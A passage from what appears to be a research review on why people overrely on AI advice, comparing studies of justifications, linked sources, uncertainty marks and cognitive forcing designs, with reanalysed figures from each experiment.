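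The placebo has to be believable, because people who notice that it is empty may think less of the AI and check more. Asking participants how accurate they think the AI is would reveal this. Another group could see a real argument of the same length, to test the effect of content. Of the maze explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues' written paths come closest to a placebo, and they did not clearly increase overreliance.

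### Scoring error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for error verifiability, which is how well a language model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, judges whether an answer is correct, both with and without the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the justification was correct. The score, v_bal, is the share of judgements made with the justification that are correct, averaged across the four groups.

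The table shows the calculation for two models on grade-school maths problems, with language models as raters.

| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 96% |
| Correct judgements: wrong answers that raters had accepted | 47% | 7% |
| Correct judgements: wrong answers that raters had rejected | 72% | 26% |
| Correct judgements: right answers that raters had rejected | 89% | 95% |
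| Correct judgements: right answers that raters had accepted | 96% | 99% |
| v_bal | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Giving each group equal weight prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting everything. Such a rater would judge both groups of right answers correctly and misjudge both groups of wrong answers, for a score of 0.5.

On these figures, the more accurate model's mistakes were much harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency across seven models and five sets of questions. But DeepSeek-V3 got only about 8 of 200 maths problems wrong, so its figures for wrong answers are based on very few cases. The raters could also reason at some length when they saw only the answer, but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the justification, which may explain some of the errors they missed.

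Zhu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with people, in which nineteen university students each judged eight competition maths answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time without it and 80.9 percent with it, a difference of about four judgements in total. There is no sign that the justifications helped, but the difference is too small to show that they did harm. The students' agreement with the language-model raters, corrected for chance, was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this high, though by the usual conventions it is moderate.

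Two ways of rewriting justifications improved the score. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten justification included notes beside the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Numbering the steps, simplifying the language or using a more formal style didn't help consistently, and all three lowered the score on the grade-school problems. Adding expressions of doubt to the model's least confident answers made little difference.

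Language models, not people, rated all these rewritten justifications. The notes beside doubtful claims also resemble the blue path in Vasconcelos and colleagues' third maze study, because they give readers the result of another system's check. Readers then have to decide how much to trust that system.

The main limitation of v_bal for studying effort is that it doesn't include time or mental work. A justification could score highly and still take ten minutes to check. The score is closer to a measure of q, the chance of being right after a check, than of C, the effort a check takes.

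### Testing an explanation before the experiment

Having a separate group check every answer, as described earlier, can show whether an explanation makes checking cheaper. For explanations, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what a person may conclude if the explanation holds up, and what they may conclude if it fails. If neither result settles whether the answer is right, the explanation probably won't save much work.
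2. Assign the people in this group at random to see the AI's answers alone, with the explanation, or with a placebo.
3. Make half of the answers wrong, using the kinds of error planned for the main experiment. Pay for correct verdicts, so that accepting everything earns no more than guessing.
4. Compare the time per verdict and the share of correct verdicts, separately for right and wrong answers. If people take 15 seconds instead of 40 but catch 70 percent of errors instead of 90, the explanation has made a poorer check cheaper.
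5. Decide beforehand how much time the explanation must save and how many errors people must still catch. If it falls short, change it before the main experiment.

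## Cheaper checks on chatbot answers

Chatbot answers often come with ways to check them, such as cited sources, quotes from a document, a written justification, marks on the most doubtful words or a search tool beside the answer. Each of these should make errors easier to find, but experiments on them have had mixed results, partly because a check can fail at three steps.

First, a check that would reveal the error has to be available. Second, people have to use it. Third, using it has to lead them to reject the wrong answer. In the earlier formula for overreliance, the checking rate, c, measures the second step. The third depends on m, the share of errors that checks miss, and f, the share of detected errors that people follow anyway.

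Effort best explains failures at the second step, which should become rarer as checks get shorter. Effort can also explain failures at the third step if people skim what they open, but not if they have read and understood the evidence.

### Sources that people have to open

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, distinguishes evidence that a user can inspect, such as a link to an official notice, from an offer to find such evidence.

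In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants could ask for sources at any time but rarely did, and ChatGPT provided them in only 17 of 48 attempts. The researchers then showed participants example prompts, including a request for sources, and had them try the same questions again. This time they got sources in 30 attempts. Asking took no less effort than before, so many participants had probably not thought of it the first time. The researchers had also told them to use follow-up prompts in the second round, which may explain some of the increase.

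Participants looked at the sources in 30 of the 47 attempts where sources were available. ChatGPT had given a wrong answer in at least 11 of those 30. Participants found the right answer in seven of these cases but accepted the wrong one in four, so some checks failed at the third step. These numbers are very small, and each person answered the same questions twice.

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. The questions were obscure enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered any given one correctly. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

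Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They increased agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

The result for links fits the effort account but doesn't isolate effort, because the researchers had asked participants not to search the internet themselves, so people without links had almost nothing to check the answers against. Adding links made a check possible, much as access to the raw data did in Manzey and colleagues' alarm experiments. An experimenter could test the effect of effort by giving everyone the same source, with a link that opens at the relevant sentence for half of them and at the top of a long page for the rest.

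Kim and colleagues also found an even easier check, which is to look for contradictions in the explanation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. ChatGPT had made this kind of mistake in the earlier study, when it wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that both had hosted twice. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. The effort account predicts this too, because noticing a contradiction takes only careful reading. But the contradictions arose naturally in the model's output, and the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also made people suspicious.

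Outside such experiments, people seem to open few sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22 percent of the time and clicked about 12 percent. Anyone using a mouse has to hover over a link to click on it, so the higher rate of hovering is weak evidence that people prefer the easier action. Better evidence comes from research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which found that people often ignored links to other pages but engaged more with evidence they could open within the page, such as from a dropdown button.

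These findings point to failure at the second step, but they don't measure overreliance. Ignoring the source for a right answer does no harm, and people may save their checks for answers that matter. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, and 11 percent reported adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they trusted the information completely if a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. The cost-benefit framework predicts this kind of behaviour, but the respondent described a change in the stakes as a change in trust, and the two could easily be confused in a questionnaire.

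### A search button beside the chatbot

*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people each answered six four-option questions. Before answering each one, they saw a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six. A button below the chatbot opened a page of Google results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

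Although a search was only one click away, 28 percent of participants never opened another source. On any given question, 36 to 38 percent opened none. Counting only ordinary websites, not chatbots or AI summaries, 82 participants visited at least one for every question and 63 never visited any. People were not detectably more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

Most participants thus seem to have followed a personal rule instead of deciding case by case. The effort account allows for such rules if some people dislike searching more than others, but the researchers didn't measure that. They did measure general trust in chatbots, and in their model the odds of visiting an ordinary website were about 15 times lower for someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher. That fits the earlier model, in which people who think the AI is more likely to be right check less. But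 participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience with this chatbot could have influenced the rating.

The true rate of not checking may be higher than 28 percent. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished the survey in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but if effort explains overreliance, they are also the people most likely to overrely. Everyone who remained had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and may have checked more because of it.

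The third step also failed, since people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that people looked for a single page that agreed with the chatbot and then stopped. Another explanation may be that the web often supported the wrong answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answers they used the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, one question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's article on the subject ranked Venezuela higher, so a careful participant could have read it and still chosen the wrong answer.

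For questions like this one, the search button let people look for evidence but didn't give them a reliable check, so the first step accounts for some of the failure. The problem also arises beyond trick questions. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate news articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true.

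People who consulted more AI sources on average were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more than usual. The difference between people may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several AIs. The researchers suggest checking one AI against another, but the AIs may share the same mistakes.

The experiment also varied the chatbot's warmth, which had nothing to do with effort. Half the participants used a warm chatbot that gave the same information with emojis and friendly remarks. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high, although they checked no less often. Agreement with right answers rose by a similar amount, but that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, which effort doesn't explain.

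### Passages and written justifications

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a long check with two shorter ones. Their 162 participants reviewed facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study and its main finding. Each person judged 15 answers, and on average 30 percent of them were wrong.

One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm had rated most relevant, and a third saw a justification written by a language model. The second and third groups had no access to the full article.

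The researchers published the share of all answers that people accepted and the share that they judged correctly. Because 30 percent of the answers were wrong, those two figures determine how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The table shows these rates, along with d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Workload (0 to 20) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
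|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 11.6 | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 9.7 | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Written justification | 25.4 | 9.5 | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |

Passages saved about 13 seconds per answer, counting only answers that people judged correctly. With passages, people accepted no more wrong answers than with the full article, but they rejected more right ones, perhaps because the three paragraphs sometimes left out the relevant fact and people took its absence as a sign of error.

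Justifications saved another 8 seconds, but people accepted about three times as many wrong answers as they did with passages. Irons and colleagues found that people with justifications were significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the other groups. Participants rated the work about equally demanding with justifications and with passages, so the effort of using either can't easily explain the difference.

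The failure was at the third step. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses to any article for which they had not opened enough of the support, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. Almost everyone in the analysis had therefore opened the justifications, though they may not have read them carefully.

Discrimination was nearly the same in all three groups, which suggests that justifications mainly made people readier to accept answers. But the average may hide a difference between two kinds of justification. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, and for some wrong answers it instead explained why the answer was wrong. Participants saw these explanations unchanged. If people rejected most of the answers with such explanations and accepted nearly all the others, their d′ would reflect the model's detection of errors more than their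 own judgement. Analysing the two kinds separately would show whether this happened.

The instructions to participants may also have encouraged acceptance. Participants were told that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the justifications, and it was prompted to defend the answers. Suppose someone knows that 70 percent of the answers are right and believes that an independent checker judges them correctly 90 percent of the time. If the checker approves an answer, that person should be about 95 percent sure it is right, so accepting it would be sensible even though the description of the checker was false.

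Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, it was similar with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, people with justifications were less accurate than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that when an AI's answer is hard to check, people may accept it to avoid the effort. But it is also harder to fit all the evidence for a summary into a short text, so the justifications may have been a worse way to check these answers. The researchers had not planned this analysis and treat it as preliminary.

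An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2023), with 16 people in each condition, found a similar trade-off. People checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but did worse when the explanation was wrong. According to Irons and colleagues, having a model argue both for and against a claim may reduce this overreliance but doesn't eliminate it.

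### Marks of uncertainty

Another way to make checking easier is to show people which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers. The language model was wrong on four of them. All participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel.

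One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
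| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Accuracy and time per question did not differ significantly between the groups. The shading was based on how probable each word was when the model produced it, not on how likely a claim was to be true. A false statement made of predictable words would have had little shading, which people may have found reassuring.

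Scores for reasoning steps made people check less. They searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without uncertainty information, and clicked on fewer links. But they still tended to check where it mattered, searching on 34 percent of questions when the model was wrong and only 16 percent when it was right. They also followed no more wrong answers than people without the scores.

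The overreliance rates are hard to interpret because each question had only two answers. People without uncertainty information followed 52 percent of wrong answers, about the rate expected from guessing, even though they had links and a search panel. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that search engines could not readily answer. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and being very confident, but got only half the questions right. For many of these questions, participants may have had no effective way to check the answer.

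The uncertainty marks may not have made checking easier either. The researchers balanced the questions between right and wrong answers, and between high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was equally common among right and wrong answers, the marks could not have helped people tell them apart, and the result would be weak evidence about whether people avoid effort.

The wording of a chatbot's answer can affect reliance even when it takes no longer to read. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. The effort account does not explain this difference.

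### Support that repeats the error

A person checking a highlighted path through a maze can see the walls, which don't depend on the AI. A language model's justification for its answer may not provide any such independent evidence. If the model has misread an article, the justification may repeat the mistake in a few clear sentences. Reading the justification takes less work than reading the article, but it is a less reliable way to check the answer.

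The earlier formula shows how this could hide an effect of effort. Suppose 40 percent of people open a linked article when the AI is wrong, and those who do miss 10 percent of the errors. If people reject every error they find, overreliance is 64 percent. Suppose the article is then replaced with a short justification that everyone reads but that conceals 60 percent of the errors. Overreliance is now 60 percent, almost the same as before.

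The shorter text raised the checking rate from 40 to 100 percent, so an experimenter who looked only at that rate would call the design a success, while one who looked only at overreliance would conclude that effort hardly matters. If everyone instead read a short passage that concealed only 20 percent of the errors, overreliance would fall to 20 percent.

Retrieved passages are usually more independent of the AI's answer than justifications are, because the software copies them from a source instead of writing them. But the choice of passages can still depend on the answer. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the search query included the AI's answer, so when the answer was wrong, the algorithm looked for paragraphs that resembled the error. It could not invent supporting text, which may be why people with passages still caught about four in five errors.

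Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, identify three ways such a system can go wrong. The answer may misrepresent the retrieved information, the software may retrieve the wrong information, or the database may be incomplete or incorrect. Comparing an answer with the passage beside it can reveal the first problem but may miss the other two.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a food-science chatbot that is asked why spinach is good for gout. The software recognised gout as a disease to look up, but not spinach as a food. The interface listed the terms it had recognised, so a user could discover the mistake only by noticing that spinach was missing. When Lee and colleagues observed six people with experience in food science, some used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the database, but nobody could check information that was in neither the retrieved evidence nor their own knowledge.

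An experiment on effort should therefore vary the length of the text supporting an answer separately from its source. Two groups could see either a short or a long passage from the original document, and two more could see model-written justifications of the same lengths. Both passages should contain the evidence needed to judge the answer, and both justifications should make the same errors. If effort matters, people should open the short versions more often and follow fewer wrong answers with the short passage than with the long one. If repeated errors are the main problem, people should follow more wrong answers with justifications than with passages at either length, even when they have opened and read the text.

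## Making people judge before they accept advice

Making an answer easier to check helps only the people who check it, and many participants in the chatbot experiments left a source or search page unopened. Other researchers kept the check the same but made people stop and think before they could accept the AI's answer. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people followed fewer wrong answers but were no more accurate overall. When the AI was wrong, they also did much worse than people who had no AI.

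### From medicine to AI advice

According to the medical research that Buçinca and colleagues draw on, many diagnostic errors come from biases and from combining information badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. One remedy is to teach clinicians about these pitfalls, which relies on them remembering the lesson later. Another, which Croskerry described in a 2003 article in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, is to use cognitive forcing functions, which intervene while clinicians are deciding. For example, a checklist makes a doctor consider possibilities that might not otherwise come to mind, and a diagnostic time-out adds a pause between the first impression and the final diagnosis. Studies of clinical decisions suggest that cognitive forcing functions improve accuracy more than teaching does.

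Buçinca and colleagues pointed to similar methods in earlier research on advice. Green and Chen reported in 2019 that people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. People who see the recommendation first may anchor on it, keeping their own answer close to it. Other researchers found that simply delaying the recommendation could improve outcomes. Fitzsimons and Lehmann showed in 2004 that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, which is a reason to show advice only on request.

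Little of this work was about effort. Anchoring depends on which answer people see first, and resistance to unsolicited advice depends on whether they feel pushed. A procedure based on these findings may therefore reduce overreliance, but that would not show whether effort caused the overreliance.

Having people answer first has also become a standard way to measure reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the widely used judge-advisor procedure, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Its participants also had to pick out the features highlighted in the AI's explanation, to ensure they read it. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a first answer, so they may understate overreliance among people who see the advice straight away.

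### The meal-planning experiment

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement, each from a separate list of about ten.

The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photo. It then suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrates, and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. On a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the AI's list with the photo.

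| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photo and the two lists of choices |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure |
| Answer first | No advice until they had chosen, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change their choice |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |
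| On request | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |

The last three designs were the forcing functions. Each person did two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. The researchers recruited 260 crowd workers and excluded 61, leaving 199. Of those excluded, 49 had chosen, in more than 55 percent of questions, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. The other 12 had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report.

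Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. Nearly all participants therefore earned no extra money for right answers. Under these conditions, the cost-benefit framework predicts a lot of overreliance with the plain designs, unless people cared about the task for other reasons.

### Less overreliance, the same accuracy

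Buçinca and colleagues mainly compared the pooled results of the two plain designs with those of the three forcing designs. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is not in the paper but can be calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
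| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong. Yet overall accuracy barely moved, which means that people must have lost on the other questions most of what they gained on these. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so for the plain designs

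0.56 = 0.75 × R + 0.25 × 0.08

where R is accuracy when the AI was right. R comes to 72 percent, and the same calculation gives 67 percent for the forcing designs. In a block of 12 questions, forcing gained people a little over half a right choice on the three with wrong advice and lost them a little under half on the nine with right advice. The loss is uncertain. A rough standard error for the difference of 5 points is 4 points, so right advice may not have suffered at all.

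These rates also give an estimate of d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong. Calculated as if the averages came from one person, d′ is 0.22 with the plain designs and 0.49 with the forcing designs. If forcing had only made people more sceptical, d′ would have stayed at 0.22, and with overreliance down to 48 percent, people would have followed only about 57 percent of right advice. They followed 67 percent, so forcing seems to have done more than make them sceptical. But a rough 95 percent interval for the rise in d′ just includes zero, and even 0.49 is poor. Part of the rise may also come from people who solved the problem themselves and never judged the advice.

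By contrast, in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, different interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 percent. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one, so a procedure that only encouraged people to override it more often would probably have lowered accuracy.

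The benefits of forcing were also weaker when Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision (both the ingredient removed and its replacement). When the AI was wrong, people made the best choice 9 percent of the time with forcing and 3 percent with the plain designs, compared with 18 percent without an AI. The share who followed the AI's whole suggestion fell only from 30 to 26 percent, not a significant change.

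### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score on a four-question need-for-cognition scale. The table's figures for right advice are again calculated from the published averages.

| Need for cognition | Design | Right advice followed (calculated) | Wrong advice followed | Right choice despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Plain | 85% | 77% | 8% |
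| High | Forcing | 81% | 57% | 29% |
| Low | Plain | 57% | 50% | 9% |
| Low | Forcing | 50% | 37% | 26% |

If people overrely on AI to avoid mental work, those who enjoy such work (people with a high need for cognition) should overrely less. With the plain designs, they overrelied more. This comparison is a misleading test of the effort account, because people with a low need for cognition also followed far less of the AI's correct advice. When the AI was wrong, they picked a different wrong ingredient 38 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the high group. Many of them may have been guessing or misreading the photo, and so avoided the AI's mistake only by making a different one.

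The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people who were already at an advantage. Overreliance fell significantly, by 20 points, among people with a high need for cognition, but the 13-point fall in the low group was not significant. Those reductions differ by only 7 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing worked better for one group. Right choices when the advice was wrong rose significantly in both groups, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The evidence for unequal benefits is somewhat stronger for the whole decision, where right choices rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high group and only from 3 to 6 percent in the low group. Participants answered the need for cognition questions after the first block, so the design they had just used might have influenced their answers.

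People rated their trust in the AI at 3.91 out of 5 with the plain designs and 3.72 with forcing. Their wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 with the plain designs and 3.62 with forcing. Neither difference was significant, but people found the forcing designs more complex. Most of the dislike came from the high group. Forcing lowered their trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low group's trust stayed at 3.93.

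Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people least liked the designs that helped them most. Their evidence is largely correlational. People who liked and trusted their design less made better choices when the AI was wrong. But participants gave these ratings after each block, when those who had noticed the AI's mistakes already had good reason to trust it less.

### Why forcing might work

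Buçinca and colleagues think that forcing makes people analyse advice they would otherwise accept out of habit. They expected that people who had answered first would be curious about why the AI disagreed with them, and that people who were made to wait would form a hypothesis and then compare it with the explanation. If they are right, people should get better at telling right advice from wrong, and the averages roughly fit that prediction.

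In the cost-benefit framework, answering first should have the largest effect, as long as people try to answer properly, because they have then already done most of the work that relying on the AI would save. The 30-second wait takes the same time whatever people do during it, so using it to think takes mental effort but no extra time. A button makes advice slightly harder to get but no harder to accept.

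Another possibility is that people commit to their first answer. They would then defend a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and underreliance would rise. This explanation applies best to the answer-first design, though someone who waits 30 seconds may also settle on an answer privately.

The improvement probably did not require a loss of trust in the AI. People with a low need for cognition trusted the AI just as much with forcing as without it, and they still made many more right choices when it was wrong. Forcing could still make people more sceptical of the AI in general, because a system that takes half a minute to process a photo may seem less capable than one that responds at once. A single question on a five-point scale is also a crude measure of trust.

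The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the published results combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between those designs, but the test was weak. They analysed 663 decisions in which the AI was wrong, grouped into 221 blocks of three, or about 44 blocks for each of the five designs. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that two forcing designs would have had to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be significant. That is nearly as much as forcing reduced overreliance, so answering first could have produced most of the benefit or very little of it.

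Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, isolated the effect of answering first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays and saw an AI's advice either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

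The radiologists agreed less with the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which fits scepticism or commitment to their first judgement better than careful analysis. Their reluctance to consult a colleague suggests commitment, since someone who merely distrusted the AI would have no reason to avoid a human's opinion. But they may also have been reluctant because they did not treat the AI's disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves.

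Deciding first did not lengthen the task either. If radiologists who saw the AI's findings at the start had used them to avoid examining the image, they should have finished sooner. They may instead have examined it for just as long but been anchored by what the AI had marked. With 19 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in time.

Clinicians may still expect to lose time. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) reports the views of six ophthalmologists, most of whom had taken part in an earlier study of an AI system at their hospital. They saw the value of making an assessment free of outside influence, but said the extra time per image would cancel out the AI's efficiency gains. Writing down the reasons for an assessment seemed repetitive to them because they already recorded the assessment in the patient's journal. They also warned that AI suggestions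 could come across as corrections rather than support.

An experimenter could separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of working it out by asking everyone to solve the problem but having only half of them record their answer before the advice appears. If commitment matters, those who record an answer should keep more of their answers, both right and wrong. If only the work matters, recording the answer should make little difference.

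### Giving up a right answer

On questions that the AI got wrong, people without an AI chose the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people in the forcing designs. A wish to avoid solving the problem can't easily explain this result for those who answered first, because they had already had to choose an ingredient.

Suppose the people who answered first averaged the same score as the three forcing designs combined, and tried as hard on their first answer as people without an AI. Of every 100 questions with wrong advice, they would have had the right ingredient on 49 at first and on 27 at the end. They would have abandoned at least 22 right answers after seeing the advice, or about 45 percent of those they started with.

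Both assumptions could be wrong. People in the on-request design who never pressed the button were in effect working without an AI, so the three designs may have had quite different averages. People who know that advice is coming may also put less work into their first answer. If they had the right ingredient on only 30 of the 100 questions at first, they could have given up as few as three right answers, and most of the shortfall would be due to careless first attempts, as the effort account predicts.

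The first answers would settle this, but the published results include only final choices. An experimenter who uses this design should report how often people's first answers were right, compare that with the accuracy of people who never expected advice, and count how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* likewise says that researchers must compare assisted decisions with a baseline of uninfluenced human decisions.

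Even a high rate of switching would not prove that people gave the AI too much weight. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, while people without it were right 42 percent of the time. If the people who had the AI were equally accurate in their first answers, then in every 100 questions they would have been wrong and the AI right on about 45, and the reverse on about 12. Switching whenever they disagreed with the AI would have gained them nearly four right answers for each one lost, and made them 75 percent accurate instead of the 57 percent they achieved. But they had only one practice question per block, so they had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was. Those who switched may have made a sensible guess about its accuracy, or they may have trusted it more than they had reason to.

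In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, however, people who initially disagreed with a wrong AI switched to its answer about 20 percent of the time. Some may have switched because finding out why the two answers differed took effort, or because they reasonably believed the AI was more accurate. The 20 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often people in these datasets gave the AI undue weight after forming a view.

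Answering twice also gives people a second look at the problem, which may change their answer whatever the AI recommends. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses data from 227 radiologists who took part in experiments with three designs. In one, 35 radiologists received AI assistance only when they reviewed the same 50 cases again, so the comparison with their first review mixes the effect of the AI with that of seeing a case twice. The other two designs avoided this by using separate cases or by varying the order of the sessions. In an answer-first experiment, the simplest solution is to ask one group to reconsider without advice, which measures how often people abandon right answers on their own.

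### Withholding part of the explanation

Another form of forcing is a partial explanation, which withholds some of the AI's reasoning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say this makes people interpret or reconstruct what is missing. Deliberately leaving people some of the work conflicts with the idea behind the maze experiments, that a full explanation should make an answer as easy as possible to check.

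Ghosh and colleagues report that approaches that make people judge before they accept advice have reduced overreliance, and give *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) as their example.

The meaning of such a reduction depends on what the partial explanation is compared with. A partial explanation makes people do more than a full one does, but it also gives them more help with checking than no explanation does. An advantage over no explanation could therefore come from easier checking alone, and only a comparison with full explanations tests forcing on its own. If the main problem is that people accept explanations passively, a partial explanation should reduce overreliance more than a full one, because it leaves a gap for them to fill. The effort account predicts the opposite, with the least overreliance where checking takes the least work.

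Even a comparison with full explanations could hide an effect of forcing, because a partial explanation also contains less information. In the earlier formula, it could raise both the share of people who check and the share of errors they miss. Suppose 60 percent of people check a full explanation and miss 10 percent of the errors, so overreliance is 46 percent. If 70 percent check a partial explanation but miss 40 percent of the errors, overreliance rises to 58 percent.

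To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give everyone the same full explanation and make half of them use it before deciding. In a maze with a highlighted path, they might have to click where the path crosses a wall, or confirm that it never does. If effort explains overreliance, this requirement should help most when checking is hard. When checking takes almost no effort, most people should do it anyway, so forcing them should change little. If many people follow wrong answers they could have checked at a glance, and the requirement prevents this, habit is a more likely cause than the effort of checking.

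### Questions about an AI's plan

Chatbots that write long documents often show a plan first, so people can catch a mistake before reading the whole draft. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions for such plans with 214 people. Participants judged AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or restructuring the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, which carried over into the draft. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

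Participants read the plan and draft, then rated how ready both were to use. One group then had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants accepted a flawed plan or draft in their feedback.

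People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and those who considered what might go wrong overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither they nor the group that did both exercises differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-might-go-wrong prompt, but its direct comparisons do not show that either is better than no prompt. The significance test also treated each person's three judgements of flawed drafts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

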